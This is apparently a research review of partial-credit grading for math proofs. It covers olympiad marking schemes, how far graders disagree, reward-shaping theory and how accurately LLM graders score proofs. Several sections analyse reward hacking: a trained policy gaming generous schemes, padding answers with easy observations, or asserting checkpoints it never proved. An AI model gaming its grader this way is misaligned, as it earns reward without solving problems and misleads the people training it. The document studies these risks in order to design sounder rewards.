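People usually argue for more partial credit because low scores discourage students who solve few problems. Chen partly accepts this and tolerates some exploitable partial-credit items on IMO problems 1 and 4, the easiest. But he suggests that an exam with four problems a day, two of them easy, could encourage the same students by giving them more chances to solve something. He also worries that generous schemes inflate scores.

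Another argument for generous partial credit is that it ranks students more finely. Two students who solved nothing may differ greatly in ability, and a scheme that gives both of them 0 hides this. Chen replies that the extra detail may reflect the people who wrote the schemes more than the students. He has often seen one contestant solve Problem 1 and get 7 while another solves nothing but collects more than 7 in partial marks. He has also often seen two contestants solve two problems each, but one finish with 14 points and the other with 19 because the scheme for the remaining problem was generous.

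This reply is convincing for a contest that awards medals, but less so when the aim is to tell weak attempts apart. Contests also differ in how much partial credit they give. Chen describes the United States as one of the countries that give the least, and the IMO as more generous.

### How far graders disagree

Both kinds of scheme work only to the extent that graders agree on what an attempt has achieved. In *Mathematics Professors' Evaluation of Students' Proofs*, Moore (2016) had four mathematicians score undergraduate proofs of elementary theorems out of 10. On five of the seven proofs, the scores differed by at least 3 points. Moore attributed the differences to the professors' own slips, their general attitude to grading, the context, and their judgement of how serious an error was and how much the student understood.

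For *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* (2021), Davies, Miller and Infante interviewed nine mathematicians at one US university about three short proofs, each in a complete version and a version with some details left out. The mathematicians first heard that a colleague had written the incomplete versions, and most accepted them. They became more critical when they heard that a student had written the same text. Some would forgive a gap in an exam but not in homework. One would give both versions of a proof full marks unless the course was teaching notation.

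These studies had only four and nine participants, so they show that large differences occur, but not how common they are. Davies and colleagues also review research that found more agreement, including a 2019 study by Weber and Czocher in which mathematicians seemed to differ only on fringe cases such as proofs by diagram or computer.

Examiners still disagree when they share a marking scheme. Zhao, Silva and Poulsen (2024), in *Autograding Mathematical Induction Proofs with Natural Language Processing*, gave nine experienced teaching assistants the same list of seven yes-or-no items, detailed notes and fifteen graded examples for each of four problems. Each assistant graded sixty student proofs by induction. On average, 86.6% of their decisions matched those of the research team. If the mismatches were independent, all seven decisions would match on only about 37% of proofs. Assistants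 who had graded at the university where the proofs came from generally did better.

Some of the grading errors came from the way the list divided the proof. One item was for stating the inductive hypothesis and another for giving its range. Assistants often marked both wrong when the student had made only one mistake. An additive scheme would then deduct two points for that one mistake.

Graders have more room to disagree when a score has several levels. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026), two reviewers used the same scheme on 171 quiz answers and gave identical scores about 45% of the time. *IMProofBench* (2025), a test of AI models on research-level proofs, had several people grade the answers to 18 questions. On a scale from 0 to 3 for overall progress, pairs of graders agreed exactly in 56.2% of comparisons and within one point in 89.6%, though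 the second figure is less impressive than it sounds because the scale has only four levels. The graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the answer contained incorrect logic, which is the kind of judgement partial credit depends on heavily.

The olympiad convention requires fewer of these judgements, but each one affects the score more. If two graders disagree about whether a gap is minor, one gives at least 5 and the other at most 2. Under an additive scheme, a dispute about one checkpoint usually changes the score by a point or two. None of these studies had graders mark the same proofs under both kinds of scheme, so they don't show which produces better agreement overall.

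The IMO settles disputes over marks by discussion. Graders from the host country, called coordinators, meet the leaders of each national team, who have read their students' scripts and argue for the credit they think the students deserve. The coordinators have to write the marking scheme before they see any scripts. Chen (vEnhance, 2025) recalls in *IMO 2024 and 2025* that this worked well for a 2024 problem whose correct strategies the coordinators could classify in advance, and most scripts scored 0, 1 or 7. On a 2025 problem, the coordinators argued at length about a deduction that he thinks no script needed, but their scheme did not cover a construction that was wrong at a single value, which did come up.

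### From contestants to trained models

Chen treats seeing a hundred past schemes by the same writer as equivalent to knowing the next one. A policy can get far more practice than that. If it makes sixteen attempts at each of 10,000 problems, it receives 160,000 scores in a single pass, often under schemes that one model wrote from one set of instructions. If answers like Bob's score above the rest of their group, they become more common even though the policy never reads a scheme. Anyone who designs a scheme for training should therefore assume that the policy will come to behave as if the scheme were public.

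Contestants also lose time for solving problems when they collect small items of partial credit. A policy may not have this reason to hold back, because it can easily add a page of simple observations unless the training limits or penalises length.

Chen's objection about adding scores across problems matters much less in training, because GRPO compares each attempt only with others at the same problem. But this also weakens his main safeguard, a limit of 2 points for unfinished work. In a contest, that limit keeps unfinished work far below the 7 points for a solution. Standard GRPO rescales the scores within each group of attempts, so the limit has an effect only if some attempt in the group scores above it.

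Deciding what earns nothing therefore matters more in training than setting the size of the small scores. Moshkov and colleagues use both safeguards in their instructions to a grader. They tell it that most incomplete attempts at hard problems earn 0 to 2 points. They also give no points for claims without proof or for exploration that reaches no established milestone, so Bob's five pages would get 0.

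The case for generosity is also different in training. A policy cannot become discouraged, but it learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts score zero. Chen's alternative of setting easier problems would leave the hardest ones unpractised. Trainers therefore have a stronger reason than examiners to reward unfinished work, but their policies also have many more chances than students to learn which kinds of unfinished work earn credit.

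Disagreement between graders also affects a model in training differently from a human contestant. A contestant may meet a lenient grader one year and a strict one the next, and at the IMO a team leader can challenge the mark. But a policy often faces the same model grader throughout its training. If that grader regularly forgives a certain kind of gap, training repeatedly rewards the policy for leaving it.

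## What theory says about rewarding partial progress

Researchers in reinforcement learning rewarded partial progress long before anyone trained language models this way. In their method, called reward shaping, the learning program receives smaller rewards along the way in addition to its usual reward for finishing a task. A shaping reward can fail by changing which behaviour is best. Even if it leaves the best behaviour unchanged, it can make that behaviour harder to find during training.

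### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), a program learned to balance on a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. According to *Reward Shaping* (2021), a blog post by FF, the program received a reward whenever it made progress towards the goal but no penalty for riding away, so it could earn more by riding in circles than by reaching the goal.

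Suppose the bicycle rides from 100 metres from the goal to 90 metres from it, then back again. If the program earns a point for each metre gained and nothing is deducted for each metre lost, it earns 10 points per loop and can repeat the loop forever. Deducting a point for each metre lost brings the total for the loop to zero.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer gives every state s (the situation at one moment) a number Φ(s), called its potential. For each move from state s to state s′, the program gets the extra reward

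F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, the discount factor, is a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal.

Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain the rule through loops. With γ = 1, a trip through three states and back to the first earns

[Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + [Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₃)] = 0

Around a loop, each potential is added once and subtracted once, so a loop of any length earns no extra reward. On a route that ends elsewhere, the extra reward adds up to the final potential minus the starting one. With a smaller γ, the potentials cancel in the same way once later rewards are discounted. If all routes also end at the same potential, the extra reward changes every policy's total by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

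Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward for moves that lacks this form changes the best policy in at least some tasks. They traced several well-known failures of reward shaping to such rewards.

### Why the rule takes partial credit back

A language model's state is the problem plus the text it has written so far, and a natural potential is the number of points that text has earned. An attempt at the polynomial problem would earn 1 point for making the reduction and 2 more for completing the pigeonhole step. But the rule's guarantee requires all attempts to end at the same potential, normally zero, so when the attempt stops, its potential drops from 3 to 0 and it loses the 3 points.

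With potential-based shaping, an incomplete proof loses its partial credit at the end, so it earns the same total reward as a blank page. A full proof also loses its 7 points and keeps only the reward for finishing. Standard GRPO gives each attempt one total reward, so adding this shaping to an all-or-nothing reward would change nothing. The intermediate rewards could help only a training method that credits the parts of an attempt separately.

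The partial credit described in earlier sections lets failed attempts keep their points, so Ng and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover it. It may still be harmless on some problems, but any guarantee has to come from the structure of the task.

### Counting the checkpoints an attempt reaches

*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) assumes that reasoning passes through intermediate results that later steps can use without deriving them again. For example, a solver can use a lemma in the same way whichever proof established it. Each of these results is a checkpoint worth one point.

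A reference solution supplies n checkpoints, the last of which is the goal, meaning the final answer. The progress φ(s) of an unfinished attempt is the number of these checkpoints it has reached. Each new segment of text earns the increase:

reward = φ(after the segment) − φ(before the segment)

An attempt keeps every checkpoint it reaches and earns credit for each one only once, so repeating steps adds no reward. The choice of checkpoints determines how closely the policy has to follow the reference. The reward is all-or-nothing if the goal is the only checkpoint, and training comes close to plain imitation if there is a checkpoint after every word.

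Counting checkpoints alone would still favour the wrong attempts. If a reference solution has five checkpoints, the last being the answer, an attempt that reaches the first four but never finds the answer scores 4. An attempt that finds the answer by a different route, sharing only the first checkpoint, scores 2. The proof of the polynomial problem by Newton's inequalities would lose points in the same way.

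Fu and colleagues fix this with a graph that records which checkpoints are prerequisites for which others. A checkpoint counts as reached if the attempt has reached everything that depends on it. Every checkpoint leads to the goal, so once an attempt reaches the goal, all the others count as reached too, working backwards. The second attempt then scores 5.

With this rule they prove that their reward and the all-or-nothing reward have the same optimal policies, provided that some policy reaches the goal almost surely, meaning with probability 1. The proof is short:

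1. The rewards for the segments add up to the final progress minus the initial progress, because everything in between cancels. The initial progress is 0, so the total is the final progress φ(s_T).
2. The total can never exceed n. It equals n exactly when the attempt reaches the goal, because the goal fills in every other checkpoint and an attempt without the goal is missing at least one.
3. A policy's average total is therefore n only if it reaches the goal with probability 1. Some policy does this by assumption, so the optimal policies are exactly those that always reach the goal.
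4. Under the all-or-nothing reward, a policy's average is its probability of success. The optimal policies are again exactly those that always reach the goal.

The proof treats φ as exact, but in practice a model has to measure it. Fu and colleagues tell their grader to check whether each stated result matches the checkpoint, not whether the reasoning behind it is sound. This can work for their problems, which have numerical answers. If a grader graded proofs this way, a text that merely asserted every checkpoint would get the maximum score, and the theorem would no longer apply to the measured score.

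Their instructions for building the graph also depart from the theorem. The model must not let a final answer stand in for specific derivations, although the worked example in the instructions links the final answer back to all but one of the earlier items. The restriction is a reasonable guard against lucky guesses. But without full credit for reaching the goal, step 2 of the proof fails, and a correct answer by an unusual route can again score less than an unfinished attempt.

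### How clear the training signal is

The theorem about optimal policies does not show that partial credit speeds up training, so Fu and colleagues also compare signal-to-noise ratios. Training uses sampled attempts to estimate how to adjust the policy. The signal is the average of this estimate, and the noise is its standard deviation. The number of attempts needed to average out the noise is inversely proportional to the square of this ratio.

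In their model, the policy reaches each of n checkpoints with the same probability p once it has reached the prerequisites. The ratio then has these orders of magnitude:

- For an all-or-nothing reward, it is p^(n/2).
- For one partial-credit score per attempt, it is 1/√n, under conditions on how the checkpoints depend on each other.
- For a separate reward at each step, it is the average number of checkpoints reached divided by the standard deviation of that number.

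With p = 0.5 and n = 10, the all-or-nothing ratio is 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03, and the ratio for one partial score is 1/√10 ≈ 0.32. The table also gives these ratios for twice as many steps.

| Reward | n = 10 | n = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| One partial score per attempt | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Separate reward per step, each step needs the one before | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Separate reward per step, steps independent | 3.2 | 4.5 |

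The formulas leave out constant factors, which can differ from row to row, so they are more reliable for showing how each row grows with n than for comparing rows at a single n. Ignoring the constants, getting a clear signal from an all-or-nothing reward takes about 1,000 attempts with ten steps and about a million with twenty. With one partial score per attempt, it takes about 10 attempts with ten steps and 20 with twenty.

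The all-or-nothing signal is weak because only one attempt in 2^n succeeds. A single partial score varies much more often, but it applies equally to every step. In a ten-step problem, an attempt that handles step 2 badly and the other nine steps well still reinforces the bad handling of step 2. Rewarding each step separately reduces this interference.

Most of the grading schemes described so far give one score per attempt, so the second row applies to them. Some realistic problems don't meet its condition. If a rare breakthrough makes many checkpoints reachable at once, their scores rise and fall together, and the ratio can drop to about √(log n)/n. A proof with one hard idea and many routine consequences roughly fits this case.

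The assumption of equal probabilities also matters. If the key step of a proof succeeds once in a thousand tries and the other steps succeed half the time, scores will differ mostly because of the other steps, so training will get a clear signal about those steps and almost none about the key one. A high ratio means training can accurately measure how to raise the partial score, but this is useful only if a higher partial score also leads to more solved problems.

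### When no policy always reaches the goal

The equivalence of the two rewards depends on some policy succeeding with probability 1. Taken literally, this is a weak requirement, because if a correct solution exists and fits within the length limit, one can define a policy that writes it out.

A real model is more limited. It has to use the same parameters for thousands of problems, and partial credit is meant for problems it almost never solves. The length limit may also be too short for any solution, in which case, Fu and colleagues note, the best a policy can do under their reward is maximise partial progress. They trained some models under such limits anyway, hoping the progress would turn into solutions once the models had a longer limit.

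They do not work out what remains of the guarantee when the best achievable success rate, p*, is below 1, but it follows from their definitions. A failed attempt scores at most n − 1. A policy that succeeds with probability P therefore averages at most

nP + (n − 1)(1 − P) = n − 1 + P

The policy with the highest success rate averages at least np*. Any policy that partial credit ranks first must match this, so

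P ≥ 1 − n(1 − p*)

With ten checkpoints and p* = 0.99, the policy that partial credit favours still succeeds at least 90% of the time. This lower bound falls to 50% when p* = 0.95 and to zero when p* = 0.90. In the last case, a policy that always reaches nine checkpoints but never finishes can score as well as one that solves the problem 90% of the time and earns nothing otherwise.

Limiting the credit for failed attempts recovers part of the guarantee. If they can earn at most c points out of n, the bound becomes

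P ≥ (np* − c) ÷ (n − c)

On a seven-point scale with p* = 0.5, Chen's limit of 2 points for failure guarantees a success rate of at least 30%. If failure can earn 6 points, no success rate above zero is guaranteed. With c = 0, the reward is all-or-nothing and the guaranteed minimum is p*.

No such limit is enough for the hardest problems, because the bound is above zero only if p* is greater than c/n. If a failed attempt can earn even one point out of seven, the bound is above zero only for a policy that could succeed more than one time in seven. Below that rate, whether partial credit leads towards solutions depends on what earns the points.

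### Why a likely, mediocre answer can stall learning

Even a reward with the right optimal policy can be slow to lead there. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study which answers gain probability while training is under way. In their model the policy gives each possible answer a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Training changes the logit of answer y at the rate

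Σ π(z) × (r(z) − V) × overlap(z, y), summed over all answers z

Here π(z) is the current probability of answer z, r(z) is its reward, V is the policy's current average reward, and the overlap measures how much a change to z also changes y. If different answers have no overlap and each has an overlap of 1 with itself, only one term remains:

rate for y = π(y) × (r(y) − V)

An answer's logit therefore rises in proportion to both its probability and how far its reward exceeds the average. Suppose a full proof scores 7 and has a probability of 0.001, while an unfinished proof scores 3 and has a probability of 0.3. The remaining probability is spread over thousands of attempts that score 0, each very rare. The average reward is 0.907, so the full proof's logit rises at a rate of 0.001 × 6.093 ≈ 0.006 and the unfinished proof's at 0.3 × 2.093 ≈ 0.63, about a hundred times faster. Because probabilities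 must add up to 1, the unfinished proof's faster rise makes the full proof less likely, even though the full proof has the highest reward.

As the policy concentrates on the unfinished proof, the average reward approaches 3, and the unfinished proof stops gaining probability. The full proof still has an advantage of about 4 points, but its probability is so small that its logit hardly moves.

The main theorem compares two training runs that start from the same policy and differ only in how they reward one mediocre answer. The first run gives that answer its true reward, which is middling, and the second gives it the lowest possible reward. If the best answer starts out rare enough, the first run takes longer to get close to the best possible reward, and the extra time grows without limit as the best answer's starting probability approaches zero. If the mediocre answer is an unfinished proof,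 and the true rewards are 1 for a full proof, between 0 and 1 for the unfinished one, and 0 for everything else, then the second run is training with an all-or-nothing reward.

The theorem states the delay as an absolute amount of time, and the proven slowdown is modest as a ratio. If the best answer starts with probability q, the first run takes time at least on the order of 1/q^(14/13), and the second takes at most on the order of 1/q. The ratio of these bounds is (1/q)^(1/13), or about 2.9 for a one-in-a-million answer, ignoring constant factors. The true ratio may be larger, since the theorem only gives a minimum.

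Several simplifications limit what the theorem implies for language models:

- There is only one problem, with a fixed list of answers, and the policy is much simpler than a neural network.
- The detailed version requires the mediocre answer to start with at least 88% of the probability. The paper's simulations also show the stall from a start of 50%, with the best answer at 5%.
- Training follows the exact average over all answers, in infinitely small steps, so even a one-in-a-million answer contributes to every update.

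Using exact averages favours the all-or-nothing reward, because a real run would almost never produce a one-in-a-million proof to reward. Shang and colleagues accept that partial credit can help when success is this rare, and cite earlier work that began with partial rewards and later switched to full correctness. Their warning applies best when the policy already finds some full solutions but writes partly correct answers much more often. They saw such a stall in a small language model that had to satisfy an easy and a hard constraint.

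For proofs, the most important assumption is that answers do not overlap. Shang and colleagues also analyse what happens without it. If making the mediocre answer more likely makes the best answer less likely, the stall gets worse, and from some starting points training never reaches the best answer. If making either answer more likely also makes the other more likely, the mediocre answer need not delay training. Enough overlap reverses the conclusion, and training fails unless the mediocre answer gets some credit.

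The two theories differ largely because they make different assumptions about whether getting better at partial progress helps with the full solution. In Fu and colleagues' model, each checkpoint is a step of the full solution, so getting better at it also makes the full solution more likely. In Shang and colleagues' main theorem, getting better at the mediocre answer does not help produce the best one. The first half of a proof is probably closer to Fu and colleagues' case. A page of special cases, or a long calculation like Bob's that cannot be finished, is closer to Shang and colleagues' case.

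The same equation shows that, without overlap, a point mistakenly given to a poor attempt has little effect if the policy already averages 4 points. If the average is close to 0, the point makes the poor attempt more likely.

### When collecting easy points beats trying

The incentive problem appears even in a choice between two ways of working. In a full attempt, the policy tries to solve the problem, earning 7 points with probability p and 1 point otherwise. Alternatively, it can collect easy checkpoints for a certain 3 points. The full attempt averages

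7p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 6p

This is less than 3 whenever p is below 1/3. A policy that solves the problem 20% of the time averages 2.2 points by trying, so it scores better by never trying. Under an all-or-nothing reward, trying would always be better.

If the easy checkpoints are worth only 1 point in total, the full attempt wins at every p above zero, because even a failure earns as much as collecting does. More generally, if collecting earns c and a failed full attempt earns f, collecting wins when

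p < (c − f) ÷ (7 − f)

The gap between c and f matters, not how generous the scheme is overall. If a failed full attempt earns 2 points instead of 1, the threshold for the three-point collector falls from 1/3 to 1/5, and if it earns 3, the threshold disappears.

Giving the easy items few points works only if serious attempts get those points too. A policy that goes straight for the main idea may never write down the easy observations. If it then scores 0 when it fails, collecting a single easy point is better for any p below 1/7. Fu and colleagues' prerequisite rule helps because an attempt that reaches a later checkpoint also gets credit for earlier ones that served only to reach it.

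Standard GRPO strengthens the incentive to collect because it divides each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group has two collectors and two full attempts. If both full attempts fail, the scores are 3, 3, 1 and 1, the standard deviation is 1, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If one succeeds, the scores are 3, 3, 7 and 1, the standard deviation is about 2.18, and the advantages are −0.23, −0.23, +1.61 and −1.15. The division shrinks the benefit of the success but leaves the advantages in the group without a success unchanged. In groups of this kind, full attempts need a success rate of about 44% to break even, compared with 33% without the division.

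These calculations use the policy's current success rate. A policy that solves a problem 20% of the time might reach 50% with practice, and trying would then average 4 points, clearly more than collecting. But training responds to how each approach scores now. If it shifts the policy towards collecting before the success rate rises, full attempts become rarer and the policy gets less of the practice that would have made them worthwhile.

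## How closely automated partial credit matches expert grades

A mistaken point does the most harm when the policy's average score is close to zero, so a grader used in training most needs to be accurate on weak attempts. Researchers usually test graders on proofs that experts have already scored. The most detailed such test uses ProofBench, the collection of problems for which Ma and colleagues generated their grading schemes.

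### The expert grades in ProofBench

Three models from 2025 (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) each wrote one proof for each of the 145 problems, 435 in all. Five experts with Putnam or national olympiad experience graded for the study, and three of them scored these 435 proofs. More than one expert graded 41% of the proofs, and their scores differed by at most one point 87.5% of the time. They discussed larger differences until they agreed.

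Two features of the study probably make automated graders look better than they are. The experts could consult an AI-written judgement while grading, which may have drawn their scores towards a model's. The experts and the automated graders also used the same grading schemes, and automated graders do worse when given a different scheme for the same problem.

Ma and colleagues report several measures of accuracy. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the grader's score and the expert's. Bias is the average of the grader's score minus the expert's, so it is positive when the grader is too generous overall. If the experts give three proofs 0, 3 and 7 and the grader gives them 2, 3 and 5, the mean absolute error is 1.33 but the bias is zero.

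### What the scheme and the reference solution add

Ma and colleagues gave six models the same proofs with no further material, with the reference solution, with the scheme, or with both. The table gives the mean absolute error in points out of 7, with the bias in brackets.

| Grader | Neither | Reference only | Scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.680 (+0.92) | 1.330 (+0.48) | 1.069 (−0.38) | 0.964 (−0.01) |
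| GPT-5 | 1.708 (+1.03) | 1.400 (+0.80) | 1.018 (−0.18) | 1.055 (+0.30) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.107 (+1.50) | 1.910 (+1.29) | 1.142 (+0.15) | 1.342 (+0.63) |
| o4-mini | 1.914 (+1.57) | 1.504 (+0.95) | 1.234 (+0.31) | 1.367 (+0.76) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.842 (+2.58) | 2.736 (+2.45) | 1.298 (+0.42) | 1.357 (+0.73) |
| GPT-4o | 3.001 (+2.61) | 2.371 (+1.89) | 1.827 (+1.00) | 2.197 (+1.82) |

The scheme reduced every grader's error more than the reference solution did. The reference solution barely reduced DeepSeek-R1's error, but the scheme cut it by more than half. Error also varied widely between models. With both the scheme and the reference solution, GPT-4o's error was more than twice o3's, and the open model Llama-3.1-70B had an error of 3.2 points.

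Only o3 did better with both documents than with the scheme alone. Giving the graders the reference as well as the scheme made all six more generous, by 0.3 to 0.8 points on average. This corrected o3, which was too strict with the scheme alone, but made most of the others too generous. o3's near-zero bias with both documents is therefore partly luck, and another model given the same material may still be biased.

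### Weak proofs receive the most false credit

Without a scheme or reference, o3 overrated weak proofs most, giving those worth 0 to 2 points an average of 1.7 points too many. It also gave an average of 1.4 points too many on problems it could not solve itself. On proofs worth 5 to 7 points, it scored 0.8 points lower than it did with both a scheme and a reference.

When o3 graded a proof for one Putnam problem with both documents, it identified a key inequality that fails for some values and gave the proof 1 point. Without the documents, it rated the same proof essentially correct and gave it 7. Ma and colleagues examined the 20 proofs on which grading with and without the documents differed most, and found that 80% combined a sophisticated presentation with a fundamental logical error.

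A further test used proofs by two small models on 36 of the problems. About 70% of these proofs earned no points, which is closer to what a policy produces on problems far beyond it. ProofGrader, the five-run version of o3, had an error of 0.43. This is much lower than its error on the main set, but the proofs averaged only about 0.85 points, so a grader that gave every proof 0 would have had an error of 0.85. o3 without the documents and GPT-4o with them both did worse than that, with errors of 1.76 and 2.46.

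Mahdavi and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested RefGrader, the procedure that builds grading schemes from forum solutions. They used two sets of model-written proofs, one for problems from the 2025 IMO and USA Mathematical Olympiad and one for problems from past IMO shortlists. When their grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had only the problem and the attempt, it separated complete proofs from incomplete ones well but almost never gave less than 3 points.

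| Method | Error on 2025 contests | Error on IMO shortlists |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and attempt only | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| Closest reference added, no scheme | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| Reference and scheme | 1.49 | 1.26 |
| Scheme weighted by approachability | 1.33 | 1.19 |
| Scheme based on milestones | 1.26 | 1.20 |
| Both approachability and milestones | 1.50 | 1.36 |

Always giving the average score would have produced errors of 1.87 and 1.68, so the grader without a reference or scheme did worse than that on both sets. As in ProofBench, most of the improvement came when the scheme was added. The shortlist errors are less precise because the experts used a four-level scale, which Mahdavi and colleagues converted to 1, 3, 5 and 7 points.

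### Accurate scores and accurate rankings

A grader can give every attempt at a problem one point too many without affecting GRPO, but it has to rank the attempts correctly and get the gaps between their scores roughly right. Ma and colleagues measured ranking with Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of proofs of the same problem. Tau is 1 if the grader and the experts put every pair in the same order and −1 if they disagree on every pair.

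Some of the differences between graders disappear by this measure. Given both documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a much larger error than o3 but a slightly higher tau (0.53 against 0.50). ProofBench has only three proofs per problem, so small differences in tau mean little.

Switching from flexible to strict instructions raised o3's error from 0.964 to 1.095 but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 1.342 to 1.231 and o4-mini's from 1.367 to 1.266. Ma and colleagues suggest that weaker graders need firmer guidance to avoid over-crediting. A shift in scores could explain the results more simply. Strict instructions lowered all three models' scores by 0.3 to 0.4 points on average, which reduced error for the two generous graders and increased it for o3, which had no bias to correct. Tau fell for all three, so flexible instructions may be better for training even with the weaker graders.

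Running the grader several times helped modestly. A single o3 run had an average error of 0.981. Taking the median of five runs reduced the error to 0.926 and put 77.7% of scores within one point of the experts'. The mean of the five runs had a slightly larger error than the median (0.940) but a higher tau (0.58, compared with 0.54). A mean can fall between whole points, so it can separate proofs that the median scores equally.

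More elaborate procedures did not reliably help. Asking the model to list a proof's mistakes and decide whether the proof was correct before scoring it reduced o4-mini's grading error from 1.367 to 1.245, but raised o3's from 0.964 to 1.065. Mahdavi and colleagues found that averaging repeated runs did not consistently improve most versions of RefGrader, so its advantage over the simple grader doesn't come just from more computing time.

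### Choosing the best of sixteen proofs

Ma and colleagues also tested whether ProofGrader could select good proofs. For each of 29 problems from 2025, o3 wrote sixteen proofs, and experts scored all 464. ProofGrader then picked the proof it scored highest for each problem. Experts gave these proofs an average score of 4.14, compared with 2.48 for those picked by a grader that only labelled proofs correct or incorrect. Perfect selection would have averaged 4.62, so ProofGrader closed 78% of the gap between the correct-or-incorrect grader and perfect selection. It also beat methods that compared proofs in pairs, which need many more model calls if every pair is compared.

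*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025), by a separate team at NVIDIA, used the same 29 problems and found less difference between the two kinds of grading. The team used two open models as graders and averaged 32 judgements of each proof. Seven-point scores were not consistently better than yes-or-no judgements for choosing a correct proof, but the proofs chosen using seven-point scores had a higher average expert score. The averaging may partly explain the smaller difference, because 32 yes-or-no judgements combine into a fairly fine scale.

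The composition of the test set also matters, because only 14 of the 29 problems had any proof that scored at least 6. On the other 15, a perfect yes-or-no grader would reject all sixteen proofs and have to pick one at random, while a seven-point grader could still pick the one that made the most progress. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues conclude that seven-point grading is better at finding the best incorrect proof. Training on problems the policy never solves requires this ability.

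They also found that a reference solution or scheme did not improve selection and made one of the two models worse at it. This conflicts with Ma and colleagues' finding that o3 selected much better with a scheme. Neither result is firm, because with 29 problems, changing one choice moves the share of correct selections by more than three percentage points. But schemes may well help more with measuring unfinished work than with deciding whether a proof is complete, which Mahdavi and colleagues' grader could do without a scheme.

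### The errors that remain

ProofGrader scored 10.8% of the ProofBench proofs more than one point above the expert score and 12.2% more than one point below it. Ma and colleagues read 50 proofs on which at least two of ProofGrader's five runs differed from the expert score by two or more points.

ProofGrader gave too much credit to some proofs that had the same structure as the scheme, with sections and lemmas in the expected places, but a false central claim. In one, o3 made several correct manipulations and then rewrote a key condition so that a whole range of values seemed always to satisfy it. ProofGrader also treated fatal errors as missing details. For example, DeepSeek-R1's whole argument depended on the claim that a certain function is never negative, which has simple counterexamples. In other cases, ProofGrader gave credit for an impressive method without checking that it applied,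 as with Gemini 2.5 Pro's elaborate argument about paths, which did not verify that the paths do not cross.

ProofGrader under-credited proofs for other reasons. Some solutions began with a wrong approach, then started again and gave a valid proof. Experts graded the final argument, but ProofGrader also penalised the false start. In other cases, it counted one mistake twice, by withholding checkpoints and then applying a deduction, or rejected a long chain of reasoning because of a mislabelled point. Algebra and geometry each accounted for about a quarter of the failures.

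Graders can also favour their own writing. With both documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own proofs 1.42 points too many on average but showed almost no bias on o3's. DeepSeek-R1 overrated its own proofs by about a point, though it overrated Gemini's almost as much. o3 scored its own proofs slightly too low. A grader used to train a policy from the same model family may therefore give the most excess credit to the kind of writing the policy already produces.

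### Why averages across many proofs look better

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind grader built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and given reference solutions and grading guidelines. The grader scored 14 models on two sets of 30 problems, and its average scores for the models had correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 with the averages from human experts. On 170 internal systems, the correlation was 0.87.

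Yet models did poorly on IMO-GradingBench, a test that the same team made from 1,000 expert-graded proofs. The grader sees only the problem and the proof, and labels the proof correct, almost correct, partially correct or incorrect. The four labels are about equally common, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The most accurate model, o3, was right 54.0% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 44.3% of the time.

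Luong and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. Graders on IMO-GradingBench have no reference or guidelines, and the test counts every mistake, while mistakes partly cancel in an average over 30 problems. If a grader's errors were independent and typically 1.5 points per proof, its error on a 30-problem average would be about 1.5 ÷ √30 ≈ 0.27 points. The models' averages on the harder set ranged from 0.2 to 4.6 points, so even a grader this noisy would rank most of them correctly.

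Training uses the individual scores, so a high correlation between model averages is weak evidence of the reward's quality. Even with the guidelines, the grader most often confused incorrect and partially correct proofs. When no attempt succeeds, that distinction determines which attempts training reinforces.

### Results from 2026 models

The graders in these studies are now old, but newer ones have not clearly matched experts. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on harder data. They created 48 flawed proofs by planting errors, such as unjustified steps and misapplied theorems, in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts graded the proofs, and their scores differed by 0.62 points on average.

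The table gives each model's mean absolute error for single grading runs, and its bias when it had both the scheme and the reference.

| Grader | Error with scheme and reference | Bias with both | Error with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 1.36 | +0.26 | 1.70 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | 1.38 | −0.62 | 2.15 |
| GPT-5 | 1.51 | +0.96 | 1.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1.62 | +1.37 | 2.06 |
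| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (better of two settings) | 1.62 | +1.18 | 1.65 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.23 | +1.94 | 1.88 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.28 | +1.90 | 1.70 |

GPT-5's error was 1.06 on ProofBench and 1.51 here, which suggests that proofs with planted errors are harder to grade, although the grading schemes and instructions also differed. On the same 48 proofs, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no better than GPT-5. The newest models in the comparison came out in April 2026, and stronger ones have been released since. Reasoning before answering made grading much more accurate. Without it, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's error was 2.36.

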